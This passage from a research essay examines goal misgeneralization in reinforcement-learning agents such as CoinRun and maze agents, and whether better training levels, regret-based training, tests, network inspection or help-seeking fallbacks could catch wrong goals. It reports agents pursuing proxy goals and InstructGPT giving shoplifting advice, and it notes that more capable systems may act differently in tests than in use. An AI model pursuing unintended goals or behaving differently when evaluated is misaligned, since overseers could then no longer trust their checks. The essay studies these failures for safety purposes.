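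This test detects ambiguity only when random variation between training runs changes the outcome. CoinRun might therefore look fully specified, because Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure across several random seeds. The inductive bias apparently favoured going right so strongly that the seed made little difference. D'Amour and colleagues call the test conservative for a related reason, which is that a handful of retrained copies explores only part of the set of possible models. If a developer retrains an agent five times and gets the same behaviour, the result is evidence about the training method, but it doesn't show that the rewards determined the goal.

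Even two parts of one system can learn to favor different things from the same levels and rewards. In CoinRun, neither the critic, which predicts future reward, nor the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, learned to favor the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to screens near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. The policy did not share this preference. In a test with a permeable end wall, the agent kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, instead of stopping there or coming back.

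Chance matters more in other tasks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, changing only the random seed. A white line appears in the red, green and blue channels of the image, so an agent has several equally good ways to find it. Exactly one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trained a single agent could not have told from its training score whether it was that one.

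An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal and the intended one do not earn exactly the same reward in training. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for each apple, loses 1 when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters but earn nothing. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The training rewards contained enough information to distinguish apples from shields, as they do for chests and keys in Keys and Chests. But an agent that valued shields too highly still did well enough in training for the wrong goal to survive.

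### Are the training levels part of the specification?

A defender of the strong form can accept all of this and still deny that the task was correctly specified. A developer gives the training algorithm a rule and a set of levels, and on the CoinRun levels the rule favoured the coin no more than the right-hand end. The defender can therefore argue that the specification was faulty and that the developer was responsible for it.

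The wording of the original papers partly supports this. Shah and colleagues identify the design objective with their scoring function $s$, but $s(f_\theta, D_{train})$ depends on the training data as well as the network. Langosco and colleagues write that the designers of the yellow-line maze may need more varied levels or a different inductive bias "to specify" the behaviour they intend in new mazes. That comes close to calling the levels part of the specification, although they also maintain that goal misgeneralization can occur when the reward function is perfectly specified.

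The defender is right about what the algorithm receives, but blames the data instead of the reward without showing that anyone could have avoided the problem. Training levels that fail to separate two goals are a process fault only if the developer could have known better. A specification can be incomplete because someone was careless or because nobody could have thought of the missing case, and calling it faulty doesn't distinguish between the two.

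The objection also makes the specification too broad. If the levels belong to it because they help determine which goal the agent learns, then so do the shape of the network, the training algorithm, the way the game encodes colour and the random seed. The specification would then include everything that went into training. "Every wrong goal comes from a faulty specification" would be true whatever the developer did, so no one could use it to tell a well-run developer from a badly run one.

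A fuller specification would not necessarily have produced the intended goal either. Shah and colleagues gave a large language model, Gopher, a written instruction and ten worked examples for evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. The model was supposed to ask the user for any unknown values and give the answer once all the values were known. Every example happened to contain exactly two unknowns. When the expression was $6 + 2$, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The instruction clearly covered this case, but the model followed the pattern in the examples instead.

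Distinguishing the reward from the levels is also useful in practice, because they need different checks. A colleague who reviewed the CoinRun reward rule line by line would have found nothing to correct, whereas a reviewer had a fair chance of spotting the flipped sign in OpenAI's code. To find the gap in the levels, someone has to think of an unintended goal and check whether any training level would penalize it, which even an organization that is excellent at code review may never do.

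So the reward was correct, provided "reward" refers only to the rule. But this supports the argument less than it first seemed to, because a correct rule does not show that the developer specified the task well. The important question is whether the developer should have chosen different levels.

### When the designers have no intention

In CoinRun, the designers' intent is clear. The yellow-line maze is harder to judge, because the agent that went to the yellow gem instead of the red line was wrong only if the designers meant it to collect lines. A designer who had thought only about yellow lines may have had no view about red lines and yellow gems.

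For such a designer, the question of whether the rule was correct has no answer in the test mazes. The rule gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal object, and neither object in those mazes is the one from training. Someone has to decide which of the two counts, and that decision is a new intention. Shah and colleagues describe the ideal objective both as hypothetical and as something the designers have in mind, but in this case the two descriptions are not equivalent. It seems reasonable to count what the designers would have said if asked before training. If they would have had no preference, the agent had no intended goal to miss, and the case cannot serve as a counterexample to the strong form.

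The absence of an intention is probably peculiar to toy tasks. A maze in which a mouse looks for coloured shapes has no purpose from which to infer what its designers would want in a case they hadn't considered. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a self-driving car might behave differently in an area where school buses are red rather than yellow. The engineers may never have discussed the colour of buses, but any of them would say at once that the car must treat a red school bus as a school bus, because that follows from the purpose of the system.

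### When the feedback itself is in doubt

InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI released in 2022, is a hard case for a different reason. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Yet when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it generated advice to pick a less closely watched part of the store, switch bar codes and bribe an employee. Shah and colleagues suggest this may be goal misgeneralization. They speculate that training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" earned about the same reward.

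Whether that is right depends on the reward, which was learned from human judgments rather than written as a formula. About 40 contract labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, such that the probability of a labeller preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ was $\sigma(r(x, A) - r(x, B))$, where $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to produce answers with high scores. Such a reward can be wrong because the labellers' instructions were wrong, the labellers judged badly, or the reward model learned their judgments imperfectly.

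The labellers' instructions are the most likely reason the model gave advice on shoplifting. Ouyang and colleagues report that they prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, because doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions that they left to later work. In the final evaluations, they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". If the training labellers followed their instructions, they would have ranked useful advice on shoplifting above a refusal, and the model would have learned the behaviour that the feedback rewarded. Its failure would then be a gap between the ideal and design objectives, which Shah and colleagues accept would not be goal misgeneralization.

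An organizational account easily explains that version. Particular people made the decision, knew that it differed from what they cared about, and published it with a warning that the model usually follows instructions even when that could cause harm. It is less obvious that they chose badly, since the choice may have been sensible for a first research system, and they openly say they allowed the model to give harmful answers on request. A faulty reward can come from a deliberate trade-off as well as an oversight.

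But the labellers may not have ranked such answers consistently. One of the InstructGPT researchers told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were probably quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time across all prompts, and to save money OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so many disagreements would have gone unnoticed. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case remains unclear. Someone could resolve it by counting how labellers ranked the answers to harmful requests in OpenAI's records, but not by observing the model's behaviour, since a model would give the same advice whether labellers had rewarded it or had seen too few such questions.

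Two of InstructGPT's smaller flaws seem easier to classify. It hedged too much, telling one user that there was no way to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions to reward humility, which would make it a fault in the feedback. The model also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training prompts with a false premise, so the gap was in the data, as it was in CoinRun.

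## Would different training levels have prevented the failures?

Changing a small share of the training levels would have largely prevented the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the same reward rule but varied how often the coin lay in a random place during training. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably on the test levels, and a larger share helped further. If the series used 100,000 levels, like the group's other experiments, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

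It can be enough for 2% of levels to separate the two goals, because the other 98% favour neither. Those few levels all favour the coin, and their effect can accumulate over a long training run.

Agents can run into coins by chance, so Langosco and colleagues estimated the failure rate of an agent that ignores coins by measuring how often an agent touched an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end of the level failed slightly less often than this baseline. Langosco and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the agent had acquired a weak attraction to coins, since one was always nearby when it received its reward. A visible coin could also alter the agent's jumps without attracting it, because the coin changes the agent's visual input. Either way, the effect was probably small, since an agent trained on the standard levels earned nearly the same reward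 when Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to it.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, using a different training algorithm and a network with a memory, also found that they could prevent the failure. They trained one group of agents with the coin placed equally often at 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along the level. These agents then collected coins anywhere in the level, including far from the training positions. The developer therefore didn't have to foresee where coins would appear later, only to avoid placing them all at the end during training.

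### How far does the cheese have to move?

Agents in the maze needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere within a region in the upper right corner, used a larger region for each successive agent, and tested each agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner had stopped being a perfect proxy long before then. Even in a region of 2 by 2 squares, the cheese is outside the corner in about three out of four levels.

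The number of levels that separate two goals matters, but so does how much reward an agent loses on each of those levels by pursuing the wrong goal. If the cheese is never more than a few steps from the corner, an agent can head for the corner and pick up the cheese when it gets close. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by 0.999, so four wasted steps reduce it by about 0.4%. This would fit Mini and colleagues' finding that an agent trained with a 5 by 5 region was more likely to go for cheese that was near. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin and doesn't turn back loses the whole reward.

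The agents' view may also matter. The CoinRun picture scrolls with the agent, so a coin 80% of the way through a level looks much like one 20% of the way through. The maze picture shows the whole maze, so an agent can learn to look for cheese in one part of it.

### Longer episodes

In the game Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. The board is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Shah and colleagues varied the training distribution by changing only the length of the training episodes. They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes.

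Only the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields they no longer needed. Those trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters in training, because a trained agent often destroys all the monsters after the first 25 steps, and they behaved almost the same as the agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped changing, so more training on short episodes would probably not have helped.

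This is good evidence for an organizational account, because the remedy required no insight into what had gone wrong. A developer that trained its agent for as long as it meant to use it would have avoided the problem, even if nobody suspected that the agent might come to value shields for their own sake.

Another of their games, Tree Gridworld, is harder to fix in this way. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops on a board with up to ten trees, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate training phase. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it chopped down nearly every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where no trees grew back once the board was empty, the agent never recovered.

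The agent's own skill created the situation in which "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" required different behavior. A developer could perhaps have prepared it by starting some runs with only two or three trees. But that would have required anticipating how a better agent would change the board, rather than looking at the boards the current agent encountered.

### When distinguishing levels are rare

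*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, shows why training levels that vary the right feature may still not prevent these failures.

They start by sorting levels. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal, both written as reward functions, and let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

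$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal. The definition treats the two goals differently because a level helps only if pursuing the proxy at the expense of the intended goal lowers the agent's return. Moving the cheese does not always create this penalty. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy scores zero, and the agent learns nothing from the level about which goal to prefer.

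The second definition describes the change from training to deployment. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In the original CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was essentially zero. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one, because the agent then incurs almost no penalty for the wrong goal until deployment.

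Training has limited time and never finds exactly the best policy. Suppose it produces a policy whose average return on the training levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of the policies training could produce pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return under the intended goal.

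The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level, and when several ways of doing so are equally good, it takes one that neglects the intended goal. Its loss is zero on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up only a share $\alpha$ of training, so the average loss is at most $\alpha$ and the policy counts as good enough. In deployment, its loss exceeds $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

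To use invented numbers, suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the proxy-following policy loses more than 0.8 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is then more than 0.008 but at most 0.01 in training, and more than 0.72 in deployment. A developer who looked only at the training score would see an agent within 0.01 of the best possible score. Even that gap would be hard to notice, because the best possible score is usually unknown.

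The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of their model, could still favour the intended goal. The CoinRun agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels therefore don't contradict the theorem. Either training got close enough to the best return for those levels to matter, or coins were easy enough for the agents to learn about.

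### An adversary that chooses the levels

If rare levels count for too little, one remedy is to make them less rare, but that seems to require knowing which levels they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose leaving the search to a second algorithm, the adversary. It looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the return the policy earns in a level and the best return obtainable there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

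Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed supply of levels. Minimax regret training instead judges each policy by the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ on which its regret is greatest, and looks for the policy whose worst case is mildest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Suppose the agent always heads for the corner. Its regret is near zero on levels where the cheese is in the corner and large on levels where it is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere. The agent now fails on most of its training levels and has a strong incentive to learn to go to the cheese. This doesn't require anyone to identify the corner as a proxy in advance.

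By Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. When the policy can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The proxy-following policy from the illustration is far from the minimax regret optimum. Its average loss in training was at most 0.01, but an adversary that offers it only distinguishing levels gives it a regret of more than 0.8.

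An adversary that looks for levels with low scores tends to find impossible ones, which score lowest but teach the agent nothing. When the researchers tried this in a maze game, the cheese was out of reach in around 80% of the levels that the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did not play well on any kind of level. An impossible level has zero regret because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that measures regret correctly would not favor it.

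The guarantee is weaker outside these ideal conditions. If the adversary finds the worst levels only approximately, the bound loosens in proportion to the adversary's error. The bound can also loosen when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. If two levels look the same at the start but require opposite first moves, no policy can avoid regret in both. The theorem also covers only the levels that someone has defined for the adversary to choose from.

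### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas on three small games, each a maze of 13 by 13 squares modelled on one of Langosco's. They mixed distinguishing levels into the training supply in shares from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with none and with nothing else. Then they tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training on a fixed supply, which researchers call domain randomization, gave these results:

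| Game | Levels that favour neither goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed for ordinary training to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

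(The classification is approximate, especially in Keys and Chests, where the cost of collecting too many keys depends on the layout.)

When a lower share of training levels varied the relevant feature, the agents played well but pursued the wrong goal. A developer could therefore have varied the right feature and still failed. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse trained with the cheese out of the corner in 1% of its levels met that situation many times over 200 million steps, but it still learned to go to the corner.

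A developer also can't treat the 2% from CoinRun, or any other figure, as a generally safe share of distinguishing levels, because the risk of failure also depends on how objects appear to the agent. In the main experiments, the network received the dish's position on six separate grids of numbers and the cheese's on only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers gave the dish a single grid as well, even ordinary training worked fairly well with very few distinguishing levels. The extra copies of the dish made ordinary training much more prone to failure, even though they are irrelevant to the reward and to the rules of the game.

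Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after the first 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the best return and so reduce $\varepsilon$. But the benefit shrank when distinguishing levels were rarer. After 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

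The first of the two regret-based methods, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the supply, estimates the agent's regret on them and stores those with the highest regret. In the other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels. The second method, ACCEL, does the same but also makes small random edits to levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, so one useful level can produce many similar ones. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

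When 1% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing levels, ordinary training failed, but every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese. ACCEL performed well in all three games even at 1 distinguishing level in 100,000, provided it could calculate regret exactly. The weaker combinations each failed below some share, because an adversary that rarely encounters distinguishing levels has few to select. Some successful agents still had specific weaknesses. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 squares of one maze, a generally reliable agent did badly at isolated positions.

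The extra computing time was modest. In the two cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training. The extra time is therefore a weak excuse for a developer of games this small, though the ratio might be different for a large system.

### When the adversary misjudges regret

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in a level. For the two cheese games, the researchers found it with a standard shortest-path algorithm. For Keys and Chests, they had a program compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests. Realistic tasks rarely allow anything like this, so they also tried an estimate that needs no special knowledge of the game: the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there.

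This estimate failed in Keys and Chests because the agent is unlikely to get high returns by chance on the distinguishing levels, where chests are scarce. On a level with three chests, for example, an agent busy collecting keys may never have opened more than one. Its best return is then about as low as its current return, so the estimated regret is close to zero and the adversary drops a level the agent would have learned from. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training, and its ability to edit levels seems to have added to the problem.

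A developer might adopt minimax regret training in good faith and end up with a worse agent than it would have had without it. Developers estimate regret because they usually don't know the best possible return, which they would need to know to check the estimate properly. This weakens the reply, which a defender of the strong form could make, that the developer should have checked how well the estimate worked.

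### Starting from zero

When the supply had no distinguishing levels and no edits could create them, the regret-based methods misgeneralized just as ordinary training did. The researchers then gave ACCEL an edit that moves the cheese to a random square or, in Keys and Chests, randomly makes either keys or chests scarce. With this edit, ACCEL created distinguishing levels and filled its store with them, and it could prevent the wrong goal even though the original supply contained none.

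The success from zero gives the defender of the strong form only limited support. Nobody told the algorithm that going to the corner was a mistake, but somebody did write the edit that moves the cheese. With a method like this, a developer has to list the features that could vary, and the algorithm works out which of them matter. That is easier than listing every wrong goal an agent might learn, since an object's position is an obvious feature to include once someone starts a list, though it is unclear whether anyone would have started one before 2021. The algorithm also cannot vary a feature that the list leaves out.

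How far a feature can vary also matters. In another Cheese in the Corner experiment, the researchers restricted the cheese in the distinguishing training levels to a square region around the corner, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere. Ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods succeeded in some cases, which suggests that an adversary can sometimes make good use of limited variety.

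### What the remedy takes for granted

Together, the experiments support the weak form of the organizational account. Wrong goals became rarer when researchers changed things that a developer controls, such as where objects lie, how long episodes last and how the training algorithm picks its levels. The experiments also weaken CoinRun as a counterexample to the strong form, since an easy remedy existed, but they leave open whether a competent search would have found it. The gridworlds are a harder case for the strong form than CoinRun, because a developer could vary the right feature in too few levels and have no way to learn from the theory how many were enough.

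The theory and the gridworld experiments also rest on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state openly. The first is that developers can train an agent in distinguishing levels once they, or the adversary, have identified them. This is trivial in a game that a program generates. For a robot or a car, it requires a simulator realistic enough that what the agent learns carries over to the real world. Even then, developers may be unable to train for some situations. Shah and colleagues point to features that stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major world war. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before 2020, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where she prefers them, and her past bookings would contain no lockdown to reveal the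 difference. A developer could add simulated lockdowns to the training, but would have to think of them first.

The second assumption is that the reward remains reliable in the distinguishing levels, as it does in CoinRun. When people or a learned model supply the reward, it is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. For example, if InstructGPT's labellers did prefer informative answers to harmful questions, training it on many more such questions would have reinforced the behaviour its designers wanted to avoid. A regret-seeking adversary would not have helped, because it would have measured regret with the same faulty reward. A model that refused to give shoplifting advice would have had high regret, so the adversary would have kept selecting those questions until the model stopped refusing.

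## Could testing, inspection or a fallback have caught the wrong goal?

A developer that left the coin at the end of every training level could still have found the problem before release by running a few test levels with the coin somewhere else. The usual test would not have revealed it, because developers normally validate an agent on new levels from the training generator, and the standard CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end.

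Testing agents on new levels with the coin in its usual place is good at detecting memorization, which is a different fault from learning the wrong goal. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained agents on only 100 CoinRun levels. The agents completed nearly all of those levels but fewer than two thirds of new ones, apparently because they had memorized the training levels. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new ones. The study's main agent failed only about 1 level in 200. But when jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, ran that agent on levels with the coin moved, it ignored the coin, as their own agents did.

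Testing on more levels of the same kind would not have caught the wrong goal, because the wrong goal and the intended goal earn the same score on them. A larger test would only measure that shared score more precisely.

Testing an agent on levels where the coin has been moved quickly shows whether it learned the wrong goal. The standard agent in *CoinRun* got the coin on 59% of such levels, so it would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of getting the coin on all of the first ten. Anyone watching the runs would probably need fewer levels to notice the problem. The test requires only a small change to the level generator and little computing, but somebody has to think of moving the coin. It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is a safe assumption for a CoinRun agent but perhaps not for more capable systems.

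Developers can rely less on a lucky guess by testing many features at once. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, for a total of 27,600 runs per agent, which is practical in a small maze. The tests also found a pattern that a narrower test could have missed. Agents that had learned to reach one object and then trained on another sometimes still valued features of the first object, even features that the second one lacked. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history. It represents the agent with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. A developer could use a model like this to decide which tests to run first, but only for features that someone has already listed.

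### Reading the network

A developer who never thinks of moving the coin might still hope to find the wrong goal by examining the network. Hilton and colleagues examined a CoinRun network this way in 2020, before anyone had published the moved-coin result. They grouped the activity of a middle layer into a few features, most of which responded to recognizable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws (spinning blades that kill the agent). Then they calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. Coins generally raised it and enemies generally lowered it.

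They checked some of these features by editing the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use them. Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws instead of 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. The feature therefore did roughly what it seemed to do. (It was not the network's only way of detecting buzzsaws, because the agent lost 32.20% of levels when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible.)

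This work was careful, and it naturally suggested that the agent valued coins. Hilton and colleagues did see that the method had a weakness, because a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and the total would be the same. Inspecting the network on ordinary levels is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as training on them.

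jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins. The coin now generally received no positive value. The single coin feature was gone too, and in its place were several features that responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. In a comment on their post, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he pointed out problems with the analysis. The moved-coin levels came from a slightly different version of the game from the one the agent had trained on. The group had also used those levels both to select the features and to measure their value, so a coin feature could have kept some value and simply missed the selection.

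Hilton and colleagues also suspected that understandable features form only where the training levels vary enough. When they trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the network's features to be interpretable, depending on the run and the judge. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven, and the judgments were subjective. If it is right, inspection will tend to be least clear about whatever stays the same across the training levels, which is also where training can fail to penalize a wrong goal.

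### The critic and the permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues studied the critic more directly. Using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, they found that it values the end of a level. The coin made no discernible difference to its average estimate at any stage. They also calculated which pixels affected the estimate most. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they could not rule out that the coin had some effect.

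In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. From this, a developer would rightly conclude that the critic had not learned to value the coin, and might reasonably infer that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. That inference would be wrong, because the agent kept running through the permeable wall in all 114 runs that got that far.

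The critic and the policy can differ in this way, even though they share the layers that process the image, because the agent does not use the critic's output to pick a move. Nothing lay beyond the wall in training, so a policy of always moving right never conflicted with a critic that favoured the wall. A developer who examines only one part of a network can therefore attribute the wrong goal to the whole agent. The critic is a tempting part to examine because its output is a single number that seems to measure what the agent values.

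The study also needed images of the end of a level without a coin, which the standard game does not normally produce. A developer who thought to collect them could have run the moved-coin test instead.

### Inside the maze agents

Mini and colleagues looked for goals inside the policy of the maze agent that had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. They found that eleven of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network track the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers.

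The researchers then tested whether these channels affected the agent's behaviour. In 200 mazes, they replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the square where the routes divide changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one value in one channel, out of 32,768 values in the layer, often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all eleven channels, so the network probably had other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers had not found.

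This is much stronger evidence about a goal than the critic study, because the researchers changed the network and saw the behaviour change. But a developer could easily draw false comfort from it, because finding the intended goal inside a network does not rule out another goal alongside it. The channels do steer the agent towards the cheese, yet the same agent goes to the corner in many mazes.

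*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later piece of interpretability research on game-playing agents, describes how a recurrent network plans its moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Understanding how a network plans is different from identifying the goal it plans for, but may help with it.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) takes another approach, training a policy that people can read from the start. The policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation that ends in an action. The paper tests the method on a small grid game in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal, without any specially designed test levels, and a later tree solved randomized layouts and was still readable. This is the best case for inspection,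 because the developer did not have to guess the proxy first. The method may not extend far beyond small games. A CoinRun image contains 12,288 colour values, and a tree that played well from those would probably be too large to read.

### Asking for help

If neither testing nor inspection finds the wrong goal, a developer can still try to limit the harm by having the agent hand over control when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on standard levels and a second, the expert, on levels where the coin had been moved. The expert stood in for a supervisor who knows the right goal. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

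Some versions of the agent asked for help when they were unsure what to do, for example when even the most probable action had a low probability. All of them got more coins than the agent did without help, but they mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when they passed it. An agent that always moves right has no reason to be unsure next to a coin, because the coin doesn't affect its next move.

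The thresholds for asking for help support the same conclusion. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold from the agent's confidence on ordinary levels, so one at the 20th percentile would make the agent ask on 20% of steps there. The agent also asked on very close to 20% of steps on the moved-coin levels. Its overall confidence had barely changed, although it was now failing at the task. A developer who used this threshold would also have to provide an expert's help on a fifth of the steps in levels where nothing was wrong.

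Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those from training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up few pixels. But an agent that asked the expert for help at random did about as well as the best detector and significantly better than the agents that asked when unsure. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert probably had more chances to steer the agent before it passed the coin.

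To see how much requests for help could improve, they trained two helpers on the moved-coin levels to decide whether the agent or the expert should act at each step. The helper given the raw image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal representation called the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. This is the main evidence that the agent's network does not represent the coin. It is indirect, because a helper that did well by detecting ledges might not have needed to find the coin. Hilton and colleagues also found a coin feature in their own, different network.

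*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, covering 23 methods in 19 environments. It deducted $\alpha \bar R$ from the agent's reward for each step of help, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always hands over control ends up with roughly zero reward. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random, with a well-chosen frequency, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The CoinRun levels in this comparison differ in difficulty rather than in the coin's position, so the result concerns agents that lack skill more than agents with a wrong goal. The paper's way of choosing among methods also required knowing how well the unaided agent would do on the test levels, which a developer who doesn't suspect a wrong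 goal would not know.

Caution has drawbacks besides taking up the expert's time. An agent that stops whenever anything looks new would be useless in games like these, where every level is new. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, therefore scores agents jointly on acting when they should and holding back when they should. It also points out that the reason to stop may become clear only after the agent has started work, and that many actions cannot be undone. The CoinRun agent that asked for help at the wall, however, could still turn back for the coin.

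Even when asking for help works, the agent still has the wrong goal. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a supervisor who knows the intended goal can reduce the damage without diagnosing the fault. This is useful to a developer, but it does not support the weak form of the organizational account, because asking for help does not make wrong goals less common.

### Agents that disagree

Another fallback is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several agents with different random seeds, lets them act when they agree and calls a person when they don't. This would probably have failed in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds, so the agents would all have run past the coin. An ensemble is better suited to rare failures, such as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's one odd agent in 512, because the other agents would almost certainly have disagreed with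 it. It requires several training runs, at about 30 hours each for an agent like Langosco's, and an interruption whenever the agents disagree about something harmless.

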